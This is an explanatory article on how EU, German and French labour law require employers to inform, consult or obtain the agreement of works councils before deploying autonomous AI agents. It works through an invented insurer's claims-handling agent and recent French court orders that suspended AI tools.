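# Notice and consultation duties before deploying autonomous AI agents inside organisations

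## Consultation duties and AI agents: the basic ideas

In many countries, an employer who plans to change how people work must first inform them, consult them or reach an agreement with them, usually through their representatives. These may be a trade union or a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them to their employer and that is separate from any union. Legislators wrote most of these rules for tools that people operate. Organisations now also use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, using software and accounts to act without a person approving each step. How far the older duties apply to AI agents depends on how much say each duty gives workers and on its trigger, the fact that makes the duty apply.

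### Four levels of involvement

| Level | What the employer must do | Who usually holds the right | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people about the system, with no duty to hear a reply | Individual workers or their representatives; sometimes customers or regulators | The employer decides |
| Consultation | Give information, hear views and answer them before carrying out the decision | A works council or other employee representatives | The employer decides |
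| Duty to bargain | Negotiate in good faith on certain subjects | A recognised union | The employer has no duty to agree |
| Co-determination | Hold off until the representatives agree | A works council, most prominently in Germany | An arbitration body decides |

An employer that has consulted properly can go ahead even if its works council unanimously objects. Under co-determination, the same employer would have to stop and either persuade the council or go to arbitration. Bargaining is harder to rank because it requires real negotiation, unlike consultation, but offers nothing to a workplace without a recognised union. One deployment (putting a system to work in real operations, including a pilot that handles real cases) can trigger several of these duties at once, each with a different holder.

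### What the 2002 directive requires

The simplest model of information and consultation is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002). It sets an EU-wide minimum, which member states may exceed in workers' favour. "Information" means that the employer gives data to the employees' representatives so that they can learn about a subject and examine it. "Consultation" means an exchange of views and the establishment of dialogue. These definitions alone would require little of employers, but Article 4 adds practical rules. Information must arrive early enough for the representatives to study it adequately. They must also be able to meet the relevant level of management, and if they give an opinion, the employer must respond with reasons.

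How much the employer owes depends on the subject:

- On the firm's activities and economic situation, it owes information only.
- On the state and probable development of employment, and on measures it plans where jobs are under threat, it owes information and consultation.
- Where a decision will probably bring "substantial changes" to the way work is organised or to the contractual relationship with employees, it must consult with a view to reaching an agreement.

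That last phrase obliges the employer to try to reach agreement, but does not make agreement a condition of going ahead. According to the encyclopedia entry *Works Council* (Max-EuP 2012), the directive does not directly refer to works councils or co-determination. National law determines who the representatives are.

The directive does not cover small firms. Each member state chooses whether to apply it to undertakings with at least 50 employees or to establishments (single units of a business) with at least 20. According to the preamble, the cut-off is meant to spare small and medium-sized firms burdens that would hinder their growth. This made sense when only a big firm could carry out a big reorganisation. But a brokerage of 15 people can now deploy the same agent as a large insurer, and under either threshold its staff have no right under the directive to be told about it.

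The word "technology" does not appear in the directive's articles. The directive's duties depend on how a decision affects work and employment, so AI agents are neither exempt nor treated specially. The International Labour Organization's Recommendation 166, which does not bind states, does refer to major changes in technology. It asks employers to consult on them as early as possible, but only where the changes are likely to lead to terminations. The EU's later AI Act leaves the 2002 duties unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Recital 92*.

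The directive has two weaknesses. Member states must let employers withhold information in specific cases where disclosure would, by objective criteria, seriously harm the business. An insurer might make that argument about its fraud checks, although the directive also requires a way to have such refusals reviewed. Member states also set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but nothing in the directive cancels a decision that an employer took without consulting.

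### Why workers have these rights

Labour lawyers tend to start from the imbalance of power between employees and the employer, who may direct, monitor and discipline them. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law*, present collective agreements as a limit on how arbitrary that control can be, and information and consultation rights as part of the same framework of workplace democracy. This is roughly an argument from consent, which holds that people who must live under a decision should have some part in it. That argument supports co-determination, or at least bargaining. The directive gives workers less than that, because an employer can consult them without obtaining their consent.

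Workers' interests are a more modest ground for consultation, and with AI the stakes are easy to see. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reported in July on planned cuts at Allianz Partners, the group's assistance and travel insurance business, as it pushed ahead with AI. The average expected effect is much smaller. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Consultation on the "probable development of employment" would at least let workers see their employer's forecast, though the forecast may be wrong. McKinsey's company survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found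 that about half as many respondents reported AI-related staff declines as had predicted them a year earlier.

Workers also know about unusual cases that a project team would probably not find in a specification. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Two bank branch managers described loan applicants whose bankruptcies had resulted from medical-insurance events or natural disasters. In the managers' professional judgement, the automated underwriting system had not taken proper account of these causes, and it gave them few ways to record an exception. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this problem is.

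An employer could get this knowledge by asking, without a statute. But the directive's preamble states that existing legal frameworks had not always stopped employers from taking serious decisions and making them public before informing and consulting employees. The preamble also lists benefits to the employer, including better risk anticipation and competitiveness, which suggests that its drafters did not think self-interest would be enough to make employers consult.

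Health and safety law provides a separate legal basis for consulting workers to detect harm. The preamble to the *Council Directive* of 1989 on safety and health at work states that workers or their representatives must know the risks and the measures against them, and must be able to help ensure that those measures are taken. The other reasons for consultation, interests and consent, matter most before a decision, but harm mostly appears afterwards, so a consultation right that ends when the agent is deployed does little to detect it.

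All four reasons could in principle support rights for each worker separately. The case for representatives is practical, since individual workers rarely have the technical expertise or bargaining power to challenge a complex system alone (*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, 2026).

### Agents at work, and an invented insurer

Definitions of agentic AI differ more in wording than in substance. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, found two features common to the definitions it compared: a level of autonomy in reaching a goal, and orchestrated collaboration among several agents in connection with their environment. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) adds that an agent works without a predefined script. A tool, by contrast, operates only when someone uses it. A chatbot that drafts a letter is a tool in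 this sense if an employee asks for the draft, reads it and sends it.

Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion say they are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Agents were still uncommon in insurance when the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) puts the number of agents at 84 of 957 generative AI uses, most of them at an early stage. EIOPA published its survey in February, so the number is probably higher by now. Insurers expected wider use within three to five years, especially in claims, underwriting and fraud detection.

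Suppose an insurer with 400 employees, 60 of them claims handlers, deploys an agent that reads incoming claims and pays those of up to €1,000 itself. The agent hands fraud checks to a second agent and sends the handlers all remaining claims, each with a proposed decision.

The insurer is invented, but Allianz already runs the parts separately. It processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In Australia, its Project Nemo uses seven agents on claims for spoiled food below AUD 500. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a planner starts the work, other agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, and another calculates the amount. An audit agent then writes a summary for a human, who decides on the payment.

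The invented insurer is well above the 2002 directive's 50-employee threshold. If its member state counts establishments instead, a claims office with all 60 handlers passes that test too. The handlers lose the small claims and receive the rest with an answer already attached. This is almost certainly a substantial change in work organisation, although the directive does not define "substantial", so the insurer very likely has to consult. It is less clear what the insurer should consult about, because the agent does not behave like the systems these rules were written for.

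### Four differences from a tool

AI regulation has a related problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks and finds that they repeatedly fail to address the design choices that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. In consultation law, the problem comes mainly from four assumptions that few statutes state but that shape what employers disclose and when.

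**The agent acts without approval of each step.** The older rules assume a human user whom the employer can train, whom the works council can ask, and who notices when the software gets something wrong. When the claims agent pays €800 for a water-damaged carpet, no handler sees the claim, so harm is harder to detect where the agent has the most freedom. Above €1,000, a handler still reviews the agent's proposed decision. But a recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that, once the system has made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending", and a handler with other claims waiting may well feel the same. Employers choose how much an agent does alone, and many are cautious. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports on a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology professionals in which most organisations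 still limited their agents' autonomy.

**It delegates.** An agent delegates when it passes part of its task to another agent or to a person. This strains the assumption of a fixed function, which lets an employer describe a system once and have the description stay true. "The system assesses claims" leaves out the second agent, which may come from another supplier, use other data and treat some customers as suspects. In a chain like Nemo's, where the designers have given each agent its task, the employer can describe the whole chain. This is harder when the agent itself chooses what to pass on and to whom. The employer can then accurately list only what the agent is able to do, which is longer and less informative than a list of what it will do.

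**It can reroute work between people.** Ponce Del Castillo and Taes list task allocation as a function of algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work. Suppose the claims agent learns that one handler closes motor claims quickly and another is patient with bereaved customers, and sends them work accordingly. After six months they have different jobs. If a manager had done this, there would be one employer decision to consult about, but the agent has made thousands of small allocations, none of them substantial. A worker at a restaurant chain told Lee and colleagues about something similar, a scheduling system that kept placing the same colleague at the bar while the crew could only guess why. One possible answer is to treat the deployment itself as the employer's decision, and everything the agent later does with the work as a consequence of it. That keeps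 the law simple, but the insurer would then have to consult at the outset about patterns that nobody has seen yet.

**An agent's permissions or model can change after launch.** Its permissions are the data, accounts, tools and spending limits its owner has given it. Raising the claims agent's limit from €1,000 to €5,000 may take a minute in a settings page, and the supplier may replace the underlying model on its own schedule. The older practice assumes that a system is presented, then introduced once. Allianz launched Nemo in under 100 days and is exploring similar agents for travel delays and simple car claims. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) therefore recommends agreements that operate before, during and after deployment, with joint monitoring of errors, workload and staffing once the system is running.

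Raising an agent's payment limit moves work away from the handlers the same day, whereas a new version of a spreadsheet still needs an employee to use it. Employers don't consult works councils about every ordinary software update. The 2002 directive deals with changes to agents better than the practice that grew up around it, because its wording covers decisions likely to change work substantially and does not limit them to the decision to launch. If a limit of €5,000 would take most of the handlers' remaining claims, raising it to that amount is arguably such a decision, and the insurer would have to consult again before making the change.

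## Duties triggered by monitoring or reorganisation: German law

Germany gives works councils more power than the 2002 directive requires. Under its Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz, BetrVG), employers must inform the council on some subjects, consult it on others and obtain its agreement on a few. Parliament added artificial intelligence to three provisions of the Act in 2021, but this gave councils no new veto. Their strongest right over software is decades older and applies when a technical system can monitor employees.

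If the invented insurer were in Germany, with all 400 employees in one establishment and a works council in office, its claims agent could trigger four sets of rights. The table draws on the official translation of the Act published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and, for most of the remedies, on an overview by the law firm Covington, *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

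| Provision | Trigger | What the council can do | If the employer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 87(1) no. 6 | Technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance | Withhold agreement until a conciliation committee decides | A court can stop or suspend the system |
| § 90 | Plans for working procedures, including the use of AI | Demand information, documents and consultation | A court can enforce these claims; the employer risks a fine |
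| § 95 | Guidelines on whom to recruit, transfer, regrade or dismiss | Withhold approval until a conciliation committee decides | A court can bar the employer from applying the guidelines |
| §§ 111–112 | A change in operations that may substantially harm many employees | Negotiate over the change and force a social plan | Affected employees can claim compensation; lawyers dispute whether a court can stop the change |

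### From "intended" to "capable": § 87(1) no. 6

The Act gives the council co-determination over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Since 1975, the Federal Labour Court has asked only whether a device is objectively capable of monitoring, regardless of the employer's purpose, although *bestimmt*, the German word translated as "designed", can also mean "intended". The literal reading, which the court rejects, would cover a time clock but exclude most office software, such as a claims system that an insurer buys to settle claims. The device must itself collect, store or process information about what employees do or how well they do it.

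Almost any system with user accounts can do that. Freshfields' *Workplace transformation* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, concludes that virtually any use of AI now falls under the provision. The law professor Benecke (2026), in *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG*, allows only narrow exceptions, such as artificial test data, fully anonymised data and tools that only assist a person's own actions.

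Where the works council has a co-determination right, the employer may not introduce the system until the co-determination procedure is over. If talks fail, either side can go to the conciliation committee (*Einigungsstelle*), to which both appoint the same number of members. The labour court appoints an independent chair if the two sides cannot agree on one. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the first is tied, and so often has the deciding vote. The employer pays the committee's costs.

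A council that opposes any use of agents probably could not prevent it. According to Benecke, the employer still decides whether to use AI and which supplier to choose. The council has a say in the system's purpose and any change to it, the handling of employee data, the use of the system to check performance, and information about how its algorithms work. Covington describes the committee's task more broadly, as deciding whether a tool may go live and on what conditions. The statute covers "introduction" as well as use, so a committee can presumably reject a particular monitoring function even if it cannot stop the employer from using AI.

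If an employer starts without agreement, the council can seek a preliminary injunction against the launch or against a system that is already running. Covington adds that measures without the necessary consent may have no legal effect, so a court could find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. If the insurer had not obtained consent, a handler who ignored the agent's allocation of claims might have done nothing wrong. For gross breaches, the council or a union can also obtain a court order under § 23(3), with a fine of up to €10,000 for disobeying it.

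### The Hamburg ChatGPT decision

On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court identified a limit to the monitoring right (24 BVGa 1/24). According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the employer, a global medical technology manufacturer, let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense. Intranet guidelines explained how to use the tools and told staff to label work that AI had helped to produce. Staff opened the tools in a browser, and the company could see neither who had an account nor what anyone typed. The group-level works council asked for an urgent order to take down the guidelines and ban the tools.

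The court refused. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* counts this among the first judicial decisions on the subject. The court dealt with four possible rights:

- **Conduct, § 87(1) no. 1.** The guidelines concerned how employees do their work, which the employer may decide alone. The council's right covers how employees behave and deal with each other in the workplace.
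- **Monitoring, § 87(1) no. 6.** The court assumed that OpenAI recorded information about users. Since the employer had no access to it, any pressure from surveillance did not come from the employer. Browsers also keep a history, but the council had already agreed rules for browsers. The labels did not count because employees added them by hand.
- **Health, § 87(1) no. 7.** The council had not pointed to any concrete danger.
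- **Planning, § 90.** The court left open whether the employer had breached this duty, because a single past breach would not justify the orders that the council wanted.

The argument about access is open to challenge. The Federal Labour Court held in 2004 that co-determination does not depend on whether the employer can access the data, and in 1987 that an employer does not avoid it simply by outsourcing the processing. Most commentators still welcomed the Hamburg decision, but they stressed its unusual facts. The works council would probably have won if employees had used company accounts or software installed on company computers.

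Hamburg is a weak precedent for agents because the employer nearly always provides them. The insurer chooses the agent, pays for it and gives it permissions, and no handler could run it from a private account. The 2026 overviews by Freshfields, Covington and Benecke cite no German ruling on an agent, so the remaining sources are the statute and the cases about older software.

### Planning and expert help: §§ 90 and 80(3)

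The Hamburg court left open the council's right under § 90, which applies whether or not a system monitors employees. The employer must inform the council in due time of plans for working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and supply the necessary documents. It must then discuss the effects on employees with the council early enough for the council's suggestions and objections to influence the plans. Freshfields warns that duties to inform can arise before a company has acquired a licence. The insurer should therefore approach its council before signing with a supplier, while the €1,000 limit and the role of the fraud-checking agent are still undecided.

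Most commentators regard the 2021 wording on AI as a clarification, since AI nearly always alters working procedures. The council still cannot block a measure under § 90, but it can go to court to obtain the required information and discussion. § 121 allows a fine of up to €10,000 for late, false or incomplete information, an amount that an insurer with 400 employees can afford. An insurer of this size must also inform a finance committee, appointed by the council, about rationalisation plans and new work methods, as long as this does not endanger trade secrets.

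The 2021 reform did more to improve councils' access to expertise. Previously, a council with a computing question had to try in-house staff and specialist literature before it could bring in an outside expert. § 80(3) now treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Council and employer must still agree on the person, the cost and the scope. The government's bill assumed one day of an expert's time at €833, which is little for assessing an agent that passes work to a second agent from another supplier. In companies with more than 300 employees, the council may also bring in a consultant if the project amounts to a change in operations.

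The Act does not define artificial intelligence. The prevailing view is that the term covers only systems that imitate human behaviour in ways nobody can fully predict. Other lawyers use the broader definition in the EU AI Act. The claims agent meets both definitions. But if the fraud checks ran on fixed rules, the insurer could refuse to pay for an expert to examine them.

### Selection guidelines: § 95(2a)

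An employer needs the council's approval for guidelines on whom it will recruit, transfer, regrade or dismiss. § 95(2a) confirms that this also applies when AI helps to draft the guidelines. If the employer and the council disagree, the employer can ask the conciliation committee to decide. If the employer has no guidelines, the council can demand them only in establishments with more than 500 employees, so the insurer's council cannot do so.

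Covington gives a tool that filters employees for redundancy as an example of AI covered by § 95. A general assistant that summarises documents would not normally be covered. The claims agent makes decisions about claims, not employees, so § 95 does not apply at launch. It would apply if the insurer later used AI to draw up the criteria for choosing which handlers to dismiss.

It is harder to tell whether a transfer has occurred when an agent gradually sends one handler all the motor claims and another all the bereaved customers. The Act defines a transfer as assignment to another work area that will probably last more than a month or that substantially changes the conditions of work. Under § 99, the insurer needs the council's consent to each transfer. If a transfer goes ahead without consent, the council can ask a court to reverse it, and an employer that defies the order faces fines of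 up to €250 a day. A court would probably find no transfer while both employees still handle ordinary claims. If the agent sent one of them nothing but suspected fraud for several months, the council would have a much stronger case, even though no manager had decided to transfer anyone.

### Change in operations: §§ 111–112

Companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote must inform and consult the works council on changes that may substantially harm the staff or a large part of it. The Act's list of such changes includes cutting back important departments, "important changes in the organization" and "entirely new work methods".

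Lawyers disagree on how often introducing AI qualifies. Benecke reports that, on the prevailing view, it regularly does. Commentators in 2023 and 2024 accepted this only in exceptional cases. They may disagree partly because they had different systems in mind. Much of the earlier commentary dealt with ChatGPT, which leaves most work processes as they are, whereas Benecke's examples include software that runs a warehouse and AI that steers group work.

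Freshfields' account comes closest to describing an agent. Under that account, operations may change even without job cuts if decision-making powers pass to AI systems and employees receive AI-generated work instructions. New methods count only if they amount to a leap that makes earlier tasks obsolete, so ongoing improvement is not enough. The claims agent decides small claims itself and distributes the rest. It affects 60 of 400 employees, or 15%, and the number of people affected is some evidence of whether a change is substantial. For claims above €1,000, the insurer could plausibly argue that its handlers still do the same work with better preparation, but no employee handles the claims below that amount any more.

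If this is a change in operations, the insurer must negotiate a reconciliation of interests and a social plan with the council. The reconciliation of interests settles whether, when and how the change goes ahead. The social plan compensates employees for their losses or pays for retraining. The conciliation committee can impose a social plan, provided that it does not burden the company unreasonably or endanger the remaining jobs. It can only mediate on the reconciliation of interests, so the council cannot use this process to force the insurer to give up the agent.

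An insurer that made the change without attempting a reconciliation would owe compensation to employees who lost their jobs or other income as a result. According to Covington, it is controversial whether a court can halt the change in the meantime.

Whether there is a social plan can depend on how lawyers classify the change. If it consists only of staff cuts, § 112a sets a minimum number of dismissals. For an establishment of 400 the minimum is 60, so the insurer would have to dismiss all its claims handlers. If the claims office were a separate establishment of 60 people, the minimum would be 12. These thresholds do not apply when the change also reorganises the work. An insurer that dismissed 20 handlers from the establishment of 400 would therefore prefer to describe the agent as an efficiency measure with some redundancies, while its council would want to call it a new way of running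 the claims department.

### Is monitoring the wrong trigger for agents?

§ 87(1) no. 6 protects employees from the pressure of knowing that a technical system is recording their work for the employer, but an agent puts no such pressure on the people it replaces. When the agent pays €800 for a damaged carpet under its own account, the log records the customer, the amount and the agent's steps, but no claims handler's work. If the insurer kept raising the agent's payment limit until no claim needed a person's approval, there would be no approvals to record either. The works council's strongest right would therefore cover less as the agent took over more of the work. Yet a drafting assistant that threatened nobody's job would need the council's agreement because it stored each user's prompts.

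Employers can already design AI systems to limit their ability to monitor staff. In April 2024 the University of Hamburg gave all its staff access to a system based on ChatGPT. All requests ran through one central university account, and the university said that it stored neither prompts nor usage data. It did not involve its staff council, the public-sector equivalent of a works council, arguing that the system could not monitor anyone. The staff council law that applies in Hamburg is similar to § 87(1) no. 6, so if the university described the system accurately, it was probably right not to involve the council.

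The insurer's agent is different because it still works with people. For each claim above €1,000, the system will normally record who approved it, when, and whether the handler changed the proposed decision. A manager could use these records to work out how fast each handler is and how often they disagree with the agent. This is performance data even if nobody plans to use it, so under the Federal Labour Court's test the insurer needs the council's agreement. An agent that routes claims according to handlers' speed goes further, since it has to measure them. The second agent might do so too, if it looked for fraud by comparing claims with the employees who approved them.

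The insurer might leave the names out by having the supplier keep the detailed logs and send back only totals. Under the Hamburg court's reasoning, the monitoring right might then no longer apply, but the 2004 ruling suggests it still would. The insurer would also lose the names it needs to find out who approved a wrong payment of €40,000.

These logs give the works council a say, but mostly over the logs themselves. A conciliation committee could forbid the insurer to rank handlers by their approvals, but it could hardly use a monitoring right to decide how many small claims should still go to people. The council can offer its agreement on the logs in exchange for concessions on staffing. An employer may accept if it is in a hurry, but otherwise it can wait for the committee to decide.

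The works council has strong rights that do not depend on monitoring, so the argument goes too far if it treats all the other rights as weak. The council can enforce a social plan. It can also enforce a say in training under § 97(2) when the employer's plans change the work so much that employees' skills are no longer sufficient, which could matter to handlers left with only the difficult claims. The employer must also consult the council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without consultation is void.

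The Act contains no right to withhold agreement because a system takes decisions or work away from people. According to Benecke, most scholars would probably see a veto over the introduction of AI as an interference with the freedom to run a business. Benecke also considers a veto unrealistic, since the alternative may be to close the site. The gap is therefore partly a deliberate choice about who runs the company, but parliament and the courts made that choice for software that employees operated, at a time when the monitoring right covered most new systems anyway.

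### Delay, uncertainty and reform

Employers complain mainly about how long co-determination takes. Freshfields says the procedure can take from a few weeks to several months, although a framework agreement on AI can make the talks easier. For agents built as quickly as Allianz's Nemo, the negotiations could take longer than the development. Employers also find it hard to predict which rights apply. Covington's overview has 14 entries, and their relevance depends on each system's features and intended use.

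In September 2026 employers called for restricting and speeding up works councils' involvement in certain cases, to give themselves more freedom in crises and restructurings (dpa-AFX, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). Employers find much of the process too slow and think some of it goes too far (Rhein-Zeitung, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). The metalworkers' union opposed the proposals (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026).

The governing coalition had already presented a package of measures for growth and jobs on 2 July (ntv, *Mit diesen 34 Veränderungen will Schwarz-Rot das Land auf Vordermann bringen*, 2026). Covington reports that the coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and that it left employers' associations and unions to work out how. In December the two sides agreed a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of co-determination,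 according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

*Koalitionsvereinbarung vor Umsetzung* (Schulze, 2026) reported in November that a draft law from the labour minister would strengthen co-determination and allow longer fixed-term contracts. The draft probably does not affect works councils' rights over AI, since in *Lang kritisiert Ausweitung sachgrundloser Befristungen* (2026) the Green politician Ricarda Lang refers to *Unternehmensmitbestimmung* (employee representation on company boards).

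Benecke attributes the problem more to works councils' lack of technical knowledge and to doubts about how to assess computer systems than to the scope of councils' rights. Benecke proposes a legal definition of AI, an automatic right to an expert in every case under § 87(1) no. 6, and more use of permanent experts. These changes might save time by reducing disputes over whether the council may have help. Klengel (2026), who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that individual councils cannot manage the risks alone and that AI will need standards that extend beyond a single company.

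Narrowing the monitoring test would help employers more directly. In 2023 the Federal Administrative Court, which hears cases about public-sector staff councils, asked whether a reasonable observer would have grounds to fear monitoring in the circumstances. If labour courts adopted that test for works councils, employers would gain some certainty, and many harmless programs would no longer need an agreement. But a council might then lose its say over an agent whose logs the employer had promised not to evaluate, without gaining a comparable right over the transfer of decisions.

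### Where there is no works council

These duties apply only where there is a works council, and most private-sector employees in Germany do not have one. Employees may elect a council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff, but they are not required to. According to the Establishment Panel of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), fewer than one in ten eligible private establishments have had a council in recent years. Large firms are far more likely to have one, so councils represent roughly two in five private-sector employees.

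Employees without a works council keep a few individual rights. Under § 81, the employer must tell each of them about planned technical systems and working procedures and how these will affect their job. If their skills will no longer be sufficient, the employer must discuss how they can adapt. It must also consult them on measures that might affect their health and safety. However, they have no conciliation committee or social plan.

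Employees without a works council can still set one up when they hear about the agent, but trying then is risky. Benecke points out that employees who prepare a first election have no special protection against dismissal for operational reasons before the formal invitation goes out. An employer that is restructuring can therefore dismiss them just when a council would matter most. If the council is elected after the agent has gone live, it will often be too late to use §§ 90 and 111, which concern plans. Covington notes that a new council can still claim the monitoring right over a system that was running before the council existed.

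## Duties triggered by effects on work, and the status of pilots: French law

In Germany, the insurer's works council has a strong say over the agent's logs and a weaker one over the work that the agent takes from the handlers. In France, Article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code requires an employer to consult its works council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), before it introduces new technology or makes an important change to working conditions, whether or not the technology can monitor anyone. The CSE cannot veto the plan, but since early 2025 French judges have ordered several employers to suspend AI tools until the consultation is over. Much of the argument has been about pilots (limited trials before general use), because employers often want to try a system on real work before consulting.

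### New technology and important projects

*Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026) quotes the article, which requires the employer to inform and consult the CSE on the organisation, management and general running of the company. The article's examples include "the introduction of new technologies" and any important alteration that changes health, safety or working conditions. Lawyers usually call such an alteration an important project.

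Until the end of 2017, the new-technology ground for consultation required the technology to be important and likely to affect employment, qualifications, pay, training or working conditions. The current text states neither condition. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025), in *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025*, concluded from the change that a new technology need not be important or affect any particular aspect of work, as long as it may affect employees' situation. Some lawyers read the text more narrowly. *L'IA suspendue*, by the law firm CMS, relies on a 1984 circular for the principle that employers need to consult only if the technology changes working conditions.

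Once the claims agent is in general use, the insurer would have to consult under either reading, since the agent changes the handlers' work. The choice of reading matters more for a pilot, because an employer can plausibly argue that a three-month change is not important, but it is harder to argue that the technology is not new.

Article L. 2312-38 separately requires an employer to consult before deciding to use any means of monitoring employees' activity. If the agent's logs show how quickly each handler approves claims, the insurer would have to consult on the logs too.

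### From consultation to suspension

The duty to consult on new technology applies in companies with at least 50 employees, according to *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), by the law firm Flichy Grangé. The insurer has 400 employees, so the duty applies to it.

The employer must consult the CSE before deciding. The Paris court, following the Court of Cassation (France's highest court for employment disputes), treats a decision as made once management commits itself firmly enough to affect the organisation of the company, even if the practical measures are still undecided. If the insurer's board resolves in March to automate small claims but leaves the choice of supplier until June, the insurer must consult the CSE before the March meeting.

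The CSE is entitled to precise written information and enough time to examine it. It usually has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives no opinion in that time, it is treated as having given a negative one. The CSE can ask a court to order the employer to supply missing information, but the request does not in itself extend the deadline.

A French CSE can vote to appoint an expert and, unlike a German works council, does not first have to agree on the person with the employer. The employer can challenge the appointment in court. According to a guide by the trade union federation Solidaires, the employer pays 80% of the cost and the CSE 20%, whether the ground for the appointment is new technology or an important project. Solidaires recommends the new-technology ground because the CSE does not have to prove an effect on health, safety or working conditions.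 It also warns that a judge may refuse the expert if the system is already in place.

The CSE's opinion is only advisory, but the employer must explain, with reasons, what it has done about it.

The stronger remedy applies when an employer skips the consultation or starts the project before it ends. The CSE can then apply to the *juge des référés*, a judge who handles urgent applications. Under Article 835 of the Code of Civil Procedure, this judge can stop a "manifestly unlawful disturbance", meaning an obvious breach of a legal rule. The judge can order the consultation, suspend the project until the consultation is complete and impose a daily penalty for disobedience. In November 2024 the Court of Cassation accepted this remedy, which the 2002 directive does not itself provide, as an appropriate measure under that directive.

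Obstructing the CSE is also a criminal offence under Article L. 2317-1, punishable by a fine of €7,500. Solidaires concedes that such fines are often too small to matter to a large company. An employer that has already reorganised work around a system probably has more to fear from having to turn it off than from the fine.

### Nanterre: a pilot that had become a deployment

On 14 February 2025 the Nanterre court applied these rules to AI tools that an employer described as still under test (24/01457). The employer was the insurer MetLife Europe, according to a privately republished copy of the order, Clawdey's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company*. In January 2024 the company had told its CSE that it planned to introduce several AI applications. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* recounts that the CSE repeatedly asked for a consultation, and the company replied that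 informing it was enough. The CSE sued in June. The company opened a consultation on 26 September, but employees were already using the tools.

On 19 November the CSE went back to court to have them suspended. It had two months to give its opinion because it had appointed an expert. A week after the application, the company could have treated silence as a negative opinion and carried on. The company argued that the time had run out, but the judge rejected this because the consultation was still open on the day the CSE applied.

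The company mainly argued that it was experimenting and had not yet deployed anything. The judge accepted that an employer may need a simple experiment before it can present a sufficiently developed plan. But in this pilot all the employees concerned were using the tools at least partly, and the judge treated it as a first implementation. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation closed, with a penalty of €1,000 a day, and awarded the CSE €5,000 in provisional damages.

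Maïté Ollivier, a lawyer at CMS, wrote in Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) that the number of employees seems to have influenced the judge significantly. Ollivier distinguishes between trying out systems in order to choose one and introducing a chosen system in stages. An employer comparing several products to find out what it needs would not have to consult, but one that has picked its product and is giving it to staff should.

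A Paris judge had made a similar distinction on 16 January 2024, in a case about a platform on which employees recorded the time they spent on each task, so that the company could compare their entries with a standard forecast. The trial was temporary, but the company had already decided to introduce a new system of this kind, so the judge held that it should have consulted first. The duty depended on how far management had made up its mind, which an employer can do before it has chosen a product.

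### Créteil and the Paris Court of Appeal: AI in a newsroom

The Créteil case of 15 July 2025 (25/00851) involved generative AI at two trade-press companies, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, both part of Infopro Digital. Their tools could improve the style of articles, transcribe recordings, summarise texts and draft articles from the transcripts. In a statement published by the journalists' union SNJ as *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, the staff representatives said management had refused to consult because it did not regard generative AI as a new technology or expect it to affect jobs or the organisation of work.

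The judge found it "not seriously contestable" that AI is a new technology, and held that its deployment in the press was likely to affect working conditions. CMS calls this the first order to expressly classify an AI tool as new technology under Article L. 2312-8. The judge suspended the tools but not the company's internal working groups on AI, so an employer may continue to study a technology that it is barred from using.

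The Paris Court of Appeal took the same approach on 21 May 2026 (25/13232). In Flichy Grangé's account, a specialist media company had regulated the use of ChatGPT and similar tools through an IT policy and offered staff an editorial assistant on its intranet. The assistant transcribed recordings, corrected and rephrased texts, and suggested headlines. The court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. Some employees' earlier use of AI on their own initiative did not release the employer from its duty. The assistant was likely to have a significant effect on working conditions and on the nature and volume of employees' tasks.

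This is very probably the appeal from Créteil, because the sector and the tools match and Créteil lies within the Paris court's jurisdiction. However, Flichy Grangé does not name the company or the lower court.

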